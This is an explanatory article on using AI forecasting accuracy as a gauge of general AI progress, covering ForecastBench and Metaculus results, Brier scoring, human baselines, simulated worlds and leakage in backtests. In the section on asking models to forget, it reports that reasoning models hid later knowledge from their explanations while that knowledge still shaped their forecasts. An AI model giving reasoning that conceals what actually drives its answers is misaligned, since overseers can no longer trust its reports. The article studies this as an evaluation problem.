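# Tracking AI forecasting ability over time as a measure of general AI progress

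## Forecasts, scores and what can change between two measurements

Since 2024 several organisations have repeatedly asked AI models to estimate the probability of future events, then scored the estimates once the outcomes were known. Most of the models are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and respond to questions in ordinary language. Much of the record comes from ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, and from a series of tournaments on Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts. Because the questions are about the future, testers can give each new generation of models a fresh set. Researchers have treated the trend in the scores as one sign of how fast AI is improving in general.

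AI forecasting results have improved steeply since 2024. In the first *ForecastBench* results (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the best models did only about as well as people with little or no forecasting experience. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from a panel of expert humans, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On Metaculus, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found professional forecasters ahead of the bots, but by a margin far too small to rule out luck. It is harder to say how much of this change is due to the models, and answering that requires first explaining what a forecast is and how it is scored.

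### What a forecasting question looks like

A forecasting question asks for the probability of a future event and includes written rules for deciding whether the event happened. Forecasters say a question "resolves" when the answer becomes known.

Some questions are generated from a template and a data series. One ForecastBench question is whether the average temperature at the weather station in Abbeville, in northern France, will be higher on a later date than on the day forecasts are due. A program fills in the dates and later takes the answer from the published record, so nobody has to interpret the outcome. The original design of ForecastBench called for a separate probability at each of eight horizons, from seven days to ten years, so the template also yields several forecasts at once.

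Other questions need judgement about an event with few precedents. A typical example from Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament is whether OpenAI would file an S-1, the registration document for a sale of shares to the public, before 15 March 2026. No data series gives the answer, so a forecaster has to weigh the company's need for money, its executives' statements to reporters, stock market sentiment and the time left. The wording also matters more for these questions. Metaculus attaches resolution criteria and fine print to settle ambiguities in advance, such as whether a confidential draft would count.

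The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that language models may have an advantage on questions like the Abbeville one, because these mostly require looking up a lot of data and working out how often something has happened before. One-off events like the OpenAI filing are arguably a better test of the skill people admire in good human forecasters.

Forecasting questions can take years to resolve. ForecastBench has included a Metaculus question, open since 2018, on whether Cavendish bananas will fall below half of world banana exports before 2035. To avoid waiting that long, Karger and colleagues scored open forecasts on questions from forecasting platforms by their distance from the previous day's crowd forecast, then replaced each provisional score once the question resolved. This is a sensible shortcut, but part of an early score measures agreement with human opinion rather than accuracy.

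### The Brier score

ForecastBench bases its results on the Brier score, which *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. The score is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right every time scores 0, one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

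Here is an invented case with two forecasters, Ana and Ben, and three questions.

| Question | Outcome | Ana says | Ana's squared error | Ben says | Ben's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | happened (1) | 0.70 | (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 | 0.95 | (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 |
| B | did not happen (0) | 0.20 | (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04 | 0.05 | (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025 |
| C | did not happen (0) | 0.40 | (0.40 − 0)² = 0.16 | 0.90 | (0.90 − 0)² = 0.81 |
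| Sum | | | 0.29 | | 0.815 |
| Brier score | | | 0.29 ÷ 3 = 0.097 | | 0.815 ÷ 3 = 0.272 |

Ben's forecasts were nearly perfect on two of the three questions, but Ben still scored worse than someone who answers 50% to every question. The one confident mistake carried a penalty of 0.81, which even perfect forecasts on the other two questions could not have offset.

Brier's original score added the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2 and was always twice the modern score. Some older research uses that scale, so its scores can't be compared directly with modern ones.

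### Calibration and honest probabilities

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that roughly 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. Brier checked this for a series of 85 rain forecasts. It rained only half the time when the forecaster put the chance of rain at 80% or more, and 7% of the time when the forecaster put it below 20%. The forecasts contained information, but the high probabilities should have been lower.

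The Brier score depends on both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, and a forecaster needs both to get near zero. Brier's paper includes an example of ten forecasts from a stretch in which it rained three times. Someone who said "30%" on all ten occasions would have been perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. That forecaster would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale, while the actual forecasts, which changed from one occasion to the next, scored about 0.095.

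It has another property, which explains why researchers trust it. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe, and strictly proper if no other answer does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper. Take someone who believes an event has a 70% chance:

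- Saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.
- Saying 100% gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.
- Saying 50% gives 0.25.

Some scoring rules that look reasonable don't reward honest forecasts. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, give the example of a linear rule, which awards a forecaster points equal to the probability assigned to whatever happened. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance then expects 0.58 points for saying 70% and 0.70 points for saying 100%, so the best strategy is always to exaggerate. Brier wrote that under his own score, by contrast, a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". The choice of rule matters for AI because developers adjust their systems to improve the score. Under a proper rule, which rewards honest forecasts,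 those adjustments push the systems towards accurate probabilities rather than exaggerated ones.

A little algebra shows what a Brier score is made of. If an event really has probability p and a forecaster says f, the expected score is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The part (f − p)² is the forecaster's own error, and it disappears when f equals p. The part p(1 − p) does not contain f at all. It is the price of living in an uncertain world, and no amount of skill brings it down: a forecaster who knows the exact odds of a 70% event should still expect to score 0.21. (Better information can help, because it changes which p is the right one. A person who has seen the signed filing is no longer dealing with a 70% event.)

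### The people and prices on the other side of the comparison

A Brier score of, say, 0.10 means little by itself, because it depends on how hard the questions are. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, contrasts the question of whether Scotland will declare independence from the UK within weeks with that of whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030. A score of 0.10 would be very poor on a list of questions like the first, but might be excellent on a list like the second. Researchers therefore compare the models' scores with those of several kinds of people.

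The general public is the easiest group to recruit. For the first round of ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues recruited 500 people through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a service that supplies survey participants. Each person answered 20 questions, and the researchers scored the median answer to each question.

Superforecasters are a harder benchmark to beat. They were identified through decades of research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, now president of the Forecasting Research Institute. In the 1980s, Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from political and economic experts. His 2005 book on the results reported that the experts did barely better than chance. But some people were much better than others. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group answered hundreds of geopolitical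 questions. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes the win to training against common biases, teams and prediction markets that rewarded careful thinking, better methods of combining forecasts, and moving the most accurate people into elite teams of "super forecasters".

*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that, two years in a row, the previous year's top performers did not slide back towards average accuracy, as they should have if they had merely been lucky. That persistence is the main reason to treat superforecasting as a skill. The scores from those years can't serve as a benchmark for today's models, though. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, by AI Impacts,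 notes that the organisers used Brier's original scale and picked questions on which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, which excludes the easy ones. ForecastBench had to recruit its own panel of 39 superforecasters, who could read one another's reasoning halfway through. Its superforecaster score is again based on a median, taken from about eight people per question, so it measures the accuracy of a small crowd rather than of any individual.

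Metaculus hires what it calls Pro forecasters. In spring 2026, ten of them answered 99 of the tournament's 297 scored questions, and Metaculus hid their answers so the bots could not copy them.

Finally, forecasts can be compared with market prices. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a rough probability, which thousands of people may have helped to set. This price is hard to beat. *The copier line*, an analysis of 423,396 resolved market forecasts on ForecastBench, found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price. The superforecasters' median did somewhat better than the price, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

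### Five things that can change

Comparing models with people works well on a single date, when everyone answers the same questions with the same news available. Measuring progress takes at least two dates, and the change to be detected is small. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future*, estimated that the best models on ForecastBench were improving by about 0.016 Brier points a year. At least five other things can move scores by 0.01 or 0.02 points, which is enough to look like a year of progress or to hide one.

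A test's questions change because old ones resolve. Suppose that a quarter of them were about events with an 80% chance and that their replacements are about events with a 90% chance. The unavoidable part of the score on those questions drops from 0.16 to 0.09, so the average over the whole test drops by 0.0175 even if nobody's forecasting improves. That is more than the yearly gain that Bastani and colleagues measured. Shifts in the mix do occur. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions resolved so far lean towards short horizons and generated questions. Good Judgment sells forecasts and so has a stake in the matter, but the observation is hard to dispute, since long-range questions resolve last. ForecastBench now corrects its scores for each question's estimated difficulty, which helps to the extent that the estimates are right.

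The world is also more predictable at some times than at others, so the same question can become easier or harder to forecast. In early March, Abbeville will almost certainly be warmer in 90 days, because it will be June by then. In mid-June, the same question is close to a coin toss. The predictability of politics also varies, but not on a known schedule. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes a reminder that good forecasters lean towards the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. A bot that follows this advice will seem more skilled in a quiet spring than in one with many coups.

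A model's knowledge can also change the score, because newer models have later knowledge cutoffs, the dates when their training data stops. Karger and colleagues use the example of whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon in 2023. This question requires a forecast from a model whose data ends before the end of that year, but only tests a later model's memory. More recent knowledge also helps on questions that are still open. If two equally capable models are asked about an election in July, the one whose data runs to May has to guess about a shorter period than the one whose data ends the previous autumn.

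The tools around the model also change quickly. GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, searches several news and research services in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will decide a question, and combines the results of multiple runs. Comparing a bare model from 2024 with a system like that from 2026 mixes improvements in the model with improvements in its tools. In Metaculus's *FutureEval* (2026), good tools of this kind improve forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, provided the model is already strong.

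The human baseline can also change or go out of date. As of July 2026, ForecastBench was still comparing new AI systems with superforecasters it had last surveyed in 2024, though it planned a new round for the autumn. Bastani and colleagues raise the possibility that those same people might do better now, partly because they can use language models themselves. Metaculus avoids stale human forecasts by having its Pros answer the same questions as the bots each season. But the Pros' performance can also vary, so if the gap narrows from one season to the next, the bots may have improved or the ten Pros may have forecast worse than usual.

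## The argument for using forecasting as an indicator of general progress

The Forecasting Research Institute has made the most explicit case for treating forecasting accuracy as a sign of wider AI progress. Bastani and colleagues give three reasons. First, good forecasting combines several skills: gathering data, reasoning about causes, thinking in probabilities and synthesizing information. Second, it is useful because people and businesses constantly act on predictions. Third, the test is hard to cheat because nobody can put the outcome of a future event into a model's training data.

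The argument that forecasting tracks general progress rests almost entirely on the mix of skills it requires, which is why Bastani and colleagues call it "a valuable proxy for general intelligence". Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) similarly call it a "natural testbed" for general-purpose AI in *ForecastBench-Sim*, a June paper from the same institute. On the question about OpenAI's share registration, for example, a model will do badly if it finds all the right news stories but can't turn them into a probability, or if it reasons well from out-of-date facts. If scores keep rising on questions like that, several abilities have probably improved, but a single score doesn't show which ones. On the Abbeville temperature question, a model could gain a lot just by getting better at using weather records.

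Usefulness is a reason to care about AI forecasts, but it isn't evidence that forecasting ability measures anything broader. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A cheap system with the same accuracy would be useful even if it could do nothing else, but then it would not be a sign of general progress.

The point about unseen answers is the most solid of the three. Many AI tests become less useful once their questions and answers appear in training data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks ForecastBench and other benchmarks, says ForecastBench has "no risk of training contamination". That is right for live questions, but a model can still take shortcuts other than memorising answers, such as copying a market price that comes with the question.

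### What "early" would have to mean

A measure can track progress without warning of what comes next. *Canaries in Technology Mines*, a 2020 workshop paper by Cremer and Whittlestone, uses the term "canary" for a warning sign that a transformative change may be near. Each canary warns of a particular event, so the canaries for human-level AI may differ from those for the automation of one industry. The term came from an article by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, his suggested canaries included fully self-driving cars and conversation systems that could answer complex queries.

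A useful warning also leaves time to act. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, want to direct attention to applications that are close enough for people to influence but whose effects have not yet appeared. The claim that "forecasting is an early indicator of AI progress" is too vague to check against that standard. A checkable version would name an event and a lead time, for example, "models will match superforecasters at least a year before they can do most of the work of AI researchers."

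To find canaries, Cremer and Whittlestone ask experts which milestones lie on the way to the event, map which milestones depend on which, and pick the ones that many others depend on. As a trial, they interviewed 25 experts about the limits of deep learning, the technique behind today's models. They then mapped the milestones on the way to AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically relevant work. The map included two of the skills involved in forecasting, causal reasoning and estimating uncertainty, but neither was a candidate canary. The two candidates were flexible memory and the ability to form abstract, symbol-like representations, because many other abilities seemed to depend on them.

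This is a problem for using forecasting as an early warning. A canary is an ability that makes many others possible, but the institute itself says that forecasting needs many other abilities, so it should improve only after they do. The more convincing the claim that forecasting combines a wide range of skills, the more it looks like a summary of progress so far. Cremer and Whittlestone's map deserves only modest weight, since they drew it themselves without the group of experts that their method calls for. But the same problem would arise on any map that shows forecasting as dependent on the abilities it combines.

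There is little direct evidence on how much warning forecasting ability would give. The automation of AI research is one obvious event to want warning of. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked researchers what evidence would considerably change their minds about it. Coding ability came up most often, in eight cases, and several people cited the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete. Three mentioned large gains in researchers' productivity. These signs are more directly related to automating AI research than forecasting is, so forecasting ability would have to improve well before they appear to add much warning.

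In at least one case, progress in mathematics served as an early sign of forecasting ability, rather than the reverse. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he no longer believes this, partly because models have begun to solve important open problems in mathematics. (De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts.)

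Alexander describes another mismatch. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that by the end of the year AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics. AI had solved one by the time Alexander wrote in November. The institute had announced only that July that AI had likely reached parity with superforecasters, so anyone waiting for parity as a warning had at most a few months' notice.

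### A ceiling nobody can see

Most tests have a maximum score of 100%, but forecasting has "no clear upper bound on accuracy" (*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*). The best Brier score anyone can expect on a test is the average across its questions of the unavoidable error, p(1 − p), where p is the event's true probability. Nobody can calculate this average for real events, because each question resolves only once and reveals an outcome rather than a probability.

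Suppose the best models improve for years and then level off at a score of 0.08. If the best attainable score is 0.075, their forecasts are nearly as good as possible. If it is 0.04, half of their score is avoidable error. The published trend would look the same in both cases, so a plateau would not show that AI had stopped improving.

The problem matters more as AI systems catch up with human forecasters. On Metaculus's head-to-head scale, where zero means equal accuracy, Wilson put a team of the top bots at −20.03 against the Pros in the second quarter of 2025 and at −0.26 in summer 2026. If the two groups stay level, both may have reached the limit of what anyone can predict, or they may be equally good and still have much room to improve. AI could still become more accurate than human experts, and *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) points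 out that an AI at superforecaster level would not predict everything perfectly.

One way round this is to build worlds in which the odds are known. In November, the institute published a much larger version of the June study, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), which used computer simulations. The researchers ran each simulated world up to a certain point, gave models a written report on its state and asked what would happen next. They then replayed the world from that point, usually 1,000 times, with different random numbers. If a city suffers a plane crash in 200 of 1,000 replays, the true probability is about 20%. A model that forecasts 30% has an excess score of (0.30 − 0.20)² = 0.01, and the best possible excess score is zero.

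The 24 models that Lee and colleagues tested had plenty of room to improve. In Freeciv, a free game modelled on the *Civilization* series, the researchers compared the models with a simple rule that bases each event's probability on how often similar events occurred in other games. On questions without a near-certain answer, the rule had an excess score of 0.074, better than the best model's 0.103 (lower is better). The models did better in Micropolis, an open-source version of *SimCity*, where 17 of 24 beat the equivalent rule. But all of them overestimated the chance of rare events. For a set of events with an average true probability of 1.5%, the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%.

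These results probably understate what the models can do. Lee and colleagues used the lowest reasoning setting wherever a model offered a choice. The simple rule also drew on other games, which the models had not seen. Because a written report leaves out part of the simulated world, an excess score of zero may be unattainable. But in a third simulation, of an epidemic, a standard set of epidemic equations used only numbers from the report and still beat all but seven of the models, which suggests that missing information is not the whole explanation.

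Simulations could help to interpret a plateau in forecasting scores. If models kept improving in simulated worlds while their scores on real events stayed flat, the plateau would more likely be due to limits on how predictable the events are than to limits in the models' ability. However, simulations can't be used to find the best attainable score for questions about elections or wars.

### Answers that arrive late

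Some of the most important forecasts are about events years away. ForecastBench's longest horizon was ten years, but the first results from Karger and colleagues covered only 7 to 180 days. The ten-year questions will resolve in 2034, when hardly anyone will still be using a model from 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute had the same difficulty with human forecasters. In 2022, it brought together 169 participants to forecast long-term risks from AI, nuclear war and other sources. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

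Short-range questions avoid most of the delay, but then the trend measures only short-range forecasting. Simulations are faster still. Ten years in a Micropolis city take about a tenth of a second to compute, so 1,000 replays finish in under two minutes. Researchers can therefore test a new model on long-range questions the day it comes out, but only on questions about simulated cities.

### Training for the test

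Accuracy could also rise because developers train for it. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* argues for doing this on a large scale. A model trained on many thousands of resolved questions might learn how often questions built from certain templates resolve "yes", or how strongly to favour the status quo. Its forecasts would improve, but it might not get better at anything else. Developers also have a motive to train for accuracy because, as Karger and colleagues note, companies have financial reasons to exaggerate their benchmark results.

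ForecastBench makes cheating harder by giving teams their questions only 24 hours before the deadline, and the original set of 1,000 questions was meant to be too long for people to answer by hand. Bastani and colleagues also separate out openly specialised systems by keeping a Baseline leaderboard for models without forecasting-specific training or extra tools. But these measures can't exclude a general model whose developer included forecasting practice in its ordinary training.

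A better reply is that general models have been improving as well. Alexander estimates that they are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. If specialised work accounted for most of the progress, the gap should be wider, unless the general models' developers were doing similar work themselves. (A later section looks at what forecasting-specific training adds.)

Giving models problems they could not have practised would also help. In the November study, Lee and colleagues suggest hiding some of a simulation's rules to see whether models can work out how an unfamiliar world behaves. They don't expect this to eliminate gaming. They also propose training forecasters in simulated worlds, though it is still unknown whether that training would carry over to real events. If it did, that would be evidence that practice can build a broader skill.

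### What yes-or-no questions leave out

Most of the record comes from short-range yes-or-no questions. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, so it doesn't test whether a model can estimate next year's economic growth or give a range for it. This would matter less if models that did well on one kind of question always did well on others.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found a case in which forecasting did not always improve with general capability. They asked models yes-or-no and numerical questions about the same Freeciv games, such as whether a civilisation's treasury would grow by a certain turn and how large it would be. For the numerical questions, models gave a range of estimates from low to high. The scoring rule for these ranges in effect applies the Brier score at every possible threshold, so it penalises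 an absurdly high upper estimate. They compared the results with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. On the yes-or-no questions, more capable models did better, with a rank correlation of 0.45 (1 would mean that the two orderings matched perfectly, and −1 that they were exactly reversed). On the numerical questions with the longest horizon, the correlation was −0.42, so more capable models tended to do worse.

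Merrill and colleagues trace this to quantities that grow faster and faster and then stop. More capable models recognise the growth and extend it further, so their errors are larger when it stops. The correlation was −0.62 in artificial epidemics of this kind, but +0.61 in series with steady growth, even though those also included crashes. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast prices during Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s, it noted that a currency reform might stabilise them, but its central estimates were about seven million times too high.

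The reversal may not be robust. In the November study, Lee and colleagues found that more capable models gave better numerical forecasts in Freeciv at every horizon. They also described the typical error differently. In historical data on measles, 82% of outcomes 20 weeks ahead were above a level that the models expected only 25% to exceed, so the forecasts were usually too low. Both descriptions could be right if most forecasts were too low and a few were enormously too high. Still, the disagreement is enough reason not to assume that a trend in yes-or-no questions holds for numerical ones.

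### Combination questions

Half of the 1,000 questions for models in the first round of ForecastBench were a harder kind that combined two ordinary yes-or-no questions. They asked for the probability that both events would happen, only the first, only the second, or neither. Karger and colleagues give two examples involving the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Whether the index reaches a record high has little to do with whether Spain wins the next men's World Cup, so a forecaster can multiply the two probabilities. But if a record high has a 40% chance and an American recession has a 30% chance, multiplying gives a 12% chance of both, and the true figure is probably lower because recessions tend to push share prices down.

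Models did badly on these questions. With combinations included, the top model, GPT-4o, had a Brier score of 0.130, compared with 0.096 for the public and 0.076 for superforecasters. The gap of 0.054 between GPT-4o and the superforecasters was about twice the gap between superforecasters and the best model on ordinary questions alone. (The scores are fairly low partly because only one of the four results can happen. Someone who gives each of them 25% scores 0.1875 rather than 0.25.)

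Because expert time was expensive, Karger and colleagues did not ask people these questions. They multiplied people's forecasts for the separate events as if the events were independent. This ignores any connection that a person would have noticed, so it probably understates human accuracy. The superforecasters' score required only good separate probabilities and multiplication, which suggests that the models' problem was more basic than a failure to see how events are linked. De Neufville remarks that AI forecasters now understand that probabilities add up to 100%, which may be part of what the 2024 models got wrong.

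By October 2025, Bastani and colleagues were describing rounds of 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions, with no combination questions listed. Since combination questions were a known weakness, later improvements in the overall score provide little evidence about whether models have overcome it.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

People making decisions often need to know what will happen *if* something else does. Alexander's example is how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. These conditional questions are hard to score, because a forecast about a Democratic victory has no outcome to compare with if the Republicans win, so there is little evidence of how well AI systems answer them. In June 2026, a forecasting researcher wrote in *World modeling the US vs Anthropic standoff on Claude Fable* that they knew of no evaluation of conditional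 accuracy. Alexander reports that the institute ran a test around November 2025, in which AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand what the question meant. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

Even a good conditional forecast may not tell a voter or minister what they want to know about cause and effect. Suppose someone asks in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The correct answer could be yes only because a bad economy turns voters against the Republican president's party and then persists into the following year. The Democratic victory would then indicate economic trouble without causing it, and a causal forecast has to distinguish the two.

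One approach is to ask many conditional questions that hold other circumstances fixed, such as the earlier state of the economy or whether the country is at war. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. Alexander writes that at least one company does something similar, although no study has measured how well it works. Such a study would be hard to design in the real world, since nobody can rerun 2026 with a different election result.

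The institute uses Freeciv because a game can be rerun. In the June study, Lee and colleagues took a saved game, changed one thing and let the game continue. In one trial they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to its treasury. The models had to forecast the result, which could be checked against what happened in the altered game. The idea goes back at least to 2017, when IARPA proposed a programme in which people would read reports on computer-played *Civilization* games and forecast how events would have differed. Lee and colleagues present their two trials as demonstrations rather than a full test.

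The November study tested ordinary conditional questions more thoroughly. Models first gave a probability for an event in Freeciv. They then learned one true fact about what happened later in the game and forecast the same event again. When the fact should have changed the probability by more than five percentage points, models changed their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. On average across all the questions, the new information barely changed their accuracy. No model beat the simple rule based on other games, even though the rule didn't use the new fact.

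For causal questions, Lee and colleagues used the simulated epidemic instead. They told models that a quarter, half or 90% of the population would receive a highly effective vaccine on day 21, and asked how many people would catch the disease afterwards. All 23 models in the comparison did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models generally did better still. This was a fairly easy kind of causal question, though, because the report described how the disease spread and the prompt stated how well the vaccine worked. No one can give a politician a similar description of the economy.

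Alexander's case for Freeciv requires the difference between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting to be similar in the game and the real world, even if the game is not as hard to forecast. Nobody has checked whether this is true. It may not hold, because Freeciv has fixed rules and its computer players follow set routines, while real governments and investors change their behaviour when circumstances change. The institute is working on a separate benchmark for conditional forecasts, and the people Alexander interviewed expected it to produce results within a few months.

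## Tests on events that have already happened

Backtests are a more common way to avoid waiting for answers than simulated worlds. In a backtest, a model forecasts real events whose outcomes the researchers already know but the model should not. This looks close to ideal for measuring progress, because the questions and search tools can stay the same from one measurement to the next. A team could ask every model released since 2023 the same thousand questions and have the scores that day.

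When a test uses past events, it is hard to keep the answers away from the models. Leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches a model. Researchers have found it in training data, search results and even the choice of questions.

### Three models with different cutoffs

Suppose that three models have knowledge cutoffs a year apart, and that a researcher backtests all three in December 2025 without letting them search.

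| Period of the questions | Model A (cutoff June 2023) | Model B (cutoff June 2024) | Model C (cutoff June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to June 2024 | has to forecast | may remember the answer | may remember the answer |
| July 2024 to June 2025 | has to forecast | has to forecast | may remember the answer |
| July to December 2025 | has to forecast from information over two years old | has to forecast from information over a year old | has to forecast from recent information |

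Only the questions in the last row are new to all three models, and even on those, Model C, the newest, has more recent information. It may also have learned answers to questions in the first two rows during training. Every row therefore favours the newest model, which makes progress look faster than it was.

The researcher could instead test each model on the six months after its own cutoff. The models' information would then be equally fresh, but they would be answering different questions, and some periods are easier to predict than others. The researcher could also let the models search for news, which can help an old model a lot. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gave models filtered search results for 300 questions that resolved between March and September 2026. GPT-OSS 120B, with a recorded cutoff of January 2024, scored within two points of Claude Opus 4.6 on a 100-point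 scale, although Claude's recorded cutoff was two years later.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers now release models sooner after their cutoffs and replace them faster. This leaves fewer and fewer usable questions for the last row of the table, and only short-range ones.

### Asking a model to forget

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can ignore what they know. The researchers gave nine models questions from Metaculus tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. About 200 of the questions had resolved before the earliest of the models' cutoffs, and about 275 after the latest.

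The models' average Brier score was about 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones, which is barely better than always saying 50%. The newer questions were not much harder, since early forecasts by Metaculus users scored 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer one. The instruction to forget closed 48% of the models' gap and left 52%. (That figure is sometimes misread as a 52% difference in Brier scores.)

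Leakage can reverse the ranking of two models. Questions from the last quarter of 2024 fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's, and DeepSeek did better on them, scoring 0.136 against 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that were new to both models, GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead, with 0.21 against 0.23.

Reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable check either. Models trained to reason at length avoided mentioning later events in 98.8% of their explanations, but the gap that remained after the instruction was larger for them than for the other models (0.097 against 0.067). *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes splitting a model's explanation into separate claims, checking the date of each and making the model rewrite its forecast from the claims that pass. This should catch claims that openly use later information, but Li and colleagues' result suggests that such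 knowledge can affect a forecast without appearing in the explanation.

It is safer to use only questions from after the cutoff, but developers publish cutoffs as guidance and don't guarantee them. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o that gave its cutoff as October 2023 and responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This could have been a good guess, because in October newspapers had discussed a possible meeting. A model's release date is a firmer limit, but using it leaves even fewer questions.

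### Search results from the future

Search engines let users restrict results to pages from before a certain date, and many backtests have relied on this. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these date filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they collected about 100 pages through Google, with results restricted to dates before the question opened. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions. On DuckDuckGo, the figure was 55%.

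Some pages had an old publication date but newer contents. A database of missile launches was dated 2017, for example, but its owners had kept adding launches until 2023. Sometimes the article itself was old, but a list of related stories beside it included a recent headline. Some dates were wrong, as on a page marked as last updated in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page could also reveal an answer by what it left out. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which made it easy to answer a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

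To measure the effect, El Lahib and colleagues took 93 questions for which at least one page revealed the answer. The model gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242 with only leak-free pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most. The effect across all questions would be smaller, because many had no page that revealed the answer. The same model also sorted the pages, and it agreed exactly with human raters only 76% of the time. Even so, a drop of 0.13 is about eight times the yearly improvement that Bastani and colleagues measured on ForecastBench.

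Leakage is also more common for older questions. About 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025, probably because older pages have had more time to change. If a researcher tests each model on questions from the months just after its cutoff, leaks will help the oldest models most. Progress would then look slower than it was, the opposite of the error in the three-model example.

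Search results can give a model hints about what will matter later, even after pages with later information are removed, because today's search engines decide which old pages come first. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became world-famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic.

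Ma and colleagues measured how relying on date limits alone affects backtest scores. Four models answered the same 300 questions without search, with date-limited search, and with date-limited search plus a filter, a second model that removed results containing later information. On a 0-to-100 scale for choosing the right answers, GLM-5 scored 45 without search, 72 with date-limited search, and 56 with the filter added. Across the four models, leaving out the filter raised scores by 12.65 to 16.35 points. The best and worst of all 27 model configurations in the main test were 11 points apart, so leaving out the filter could affect scores more than the choice of model.

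Not all of that increase came from leaks. The filter kept only 40% to 43% of the results, and it also removed legitimate ones, such as published schedules of future events. But few leaks got through. In a separate check of 10,000 results that had passed the filter, 1.37% contained facts from after the cutoff.

### Questions chosen with hindsight

A backtest can leak answers even if the model has no memory of the events and never searches. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a researcher who included the question in a 2025 backtest could only have known the answer if it was "no". A model that has the date of the test can infer that answer. Researchers can avoid this leak by using a question only after its deadline has passed, when either answer would have been possible.

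Questions written afterwards from news reports have a different bias. News reports mostly cover things that happened, and they contain details nobody would have asked about in advance. One question in Daily Oracle, a dataset built from daily news, asks about the discovery of a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Such specific wording strongly suggests that the answer is "yes".

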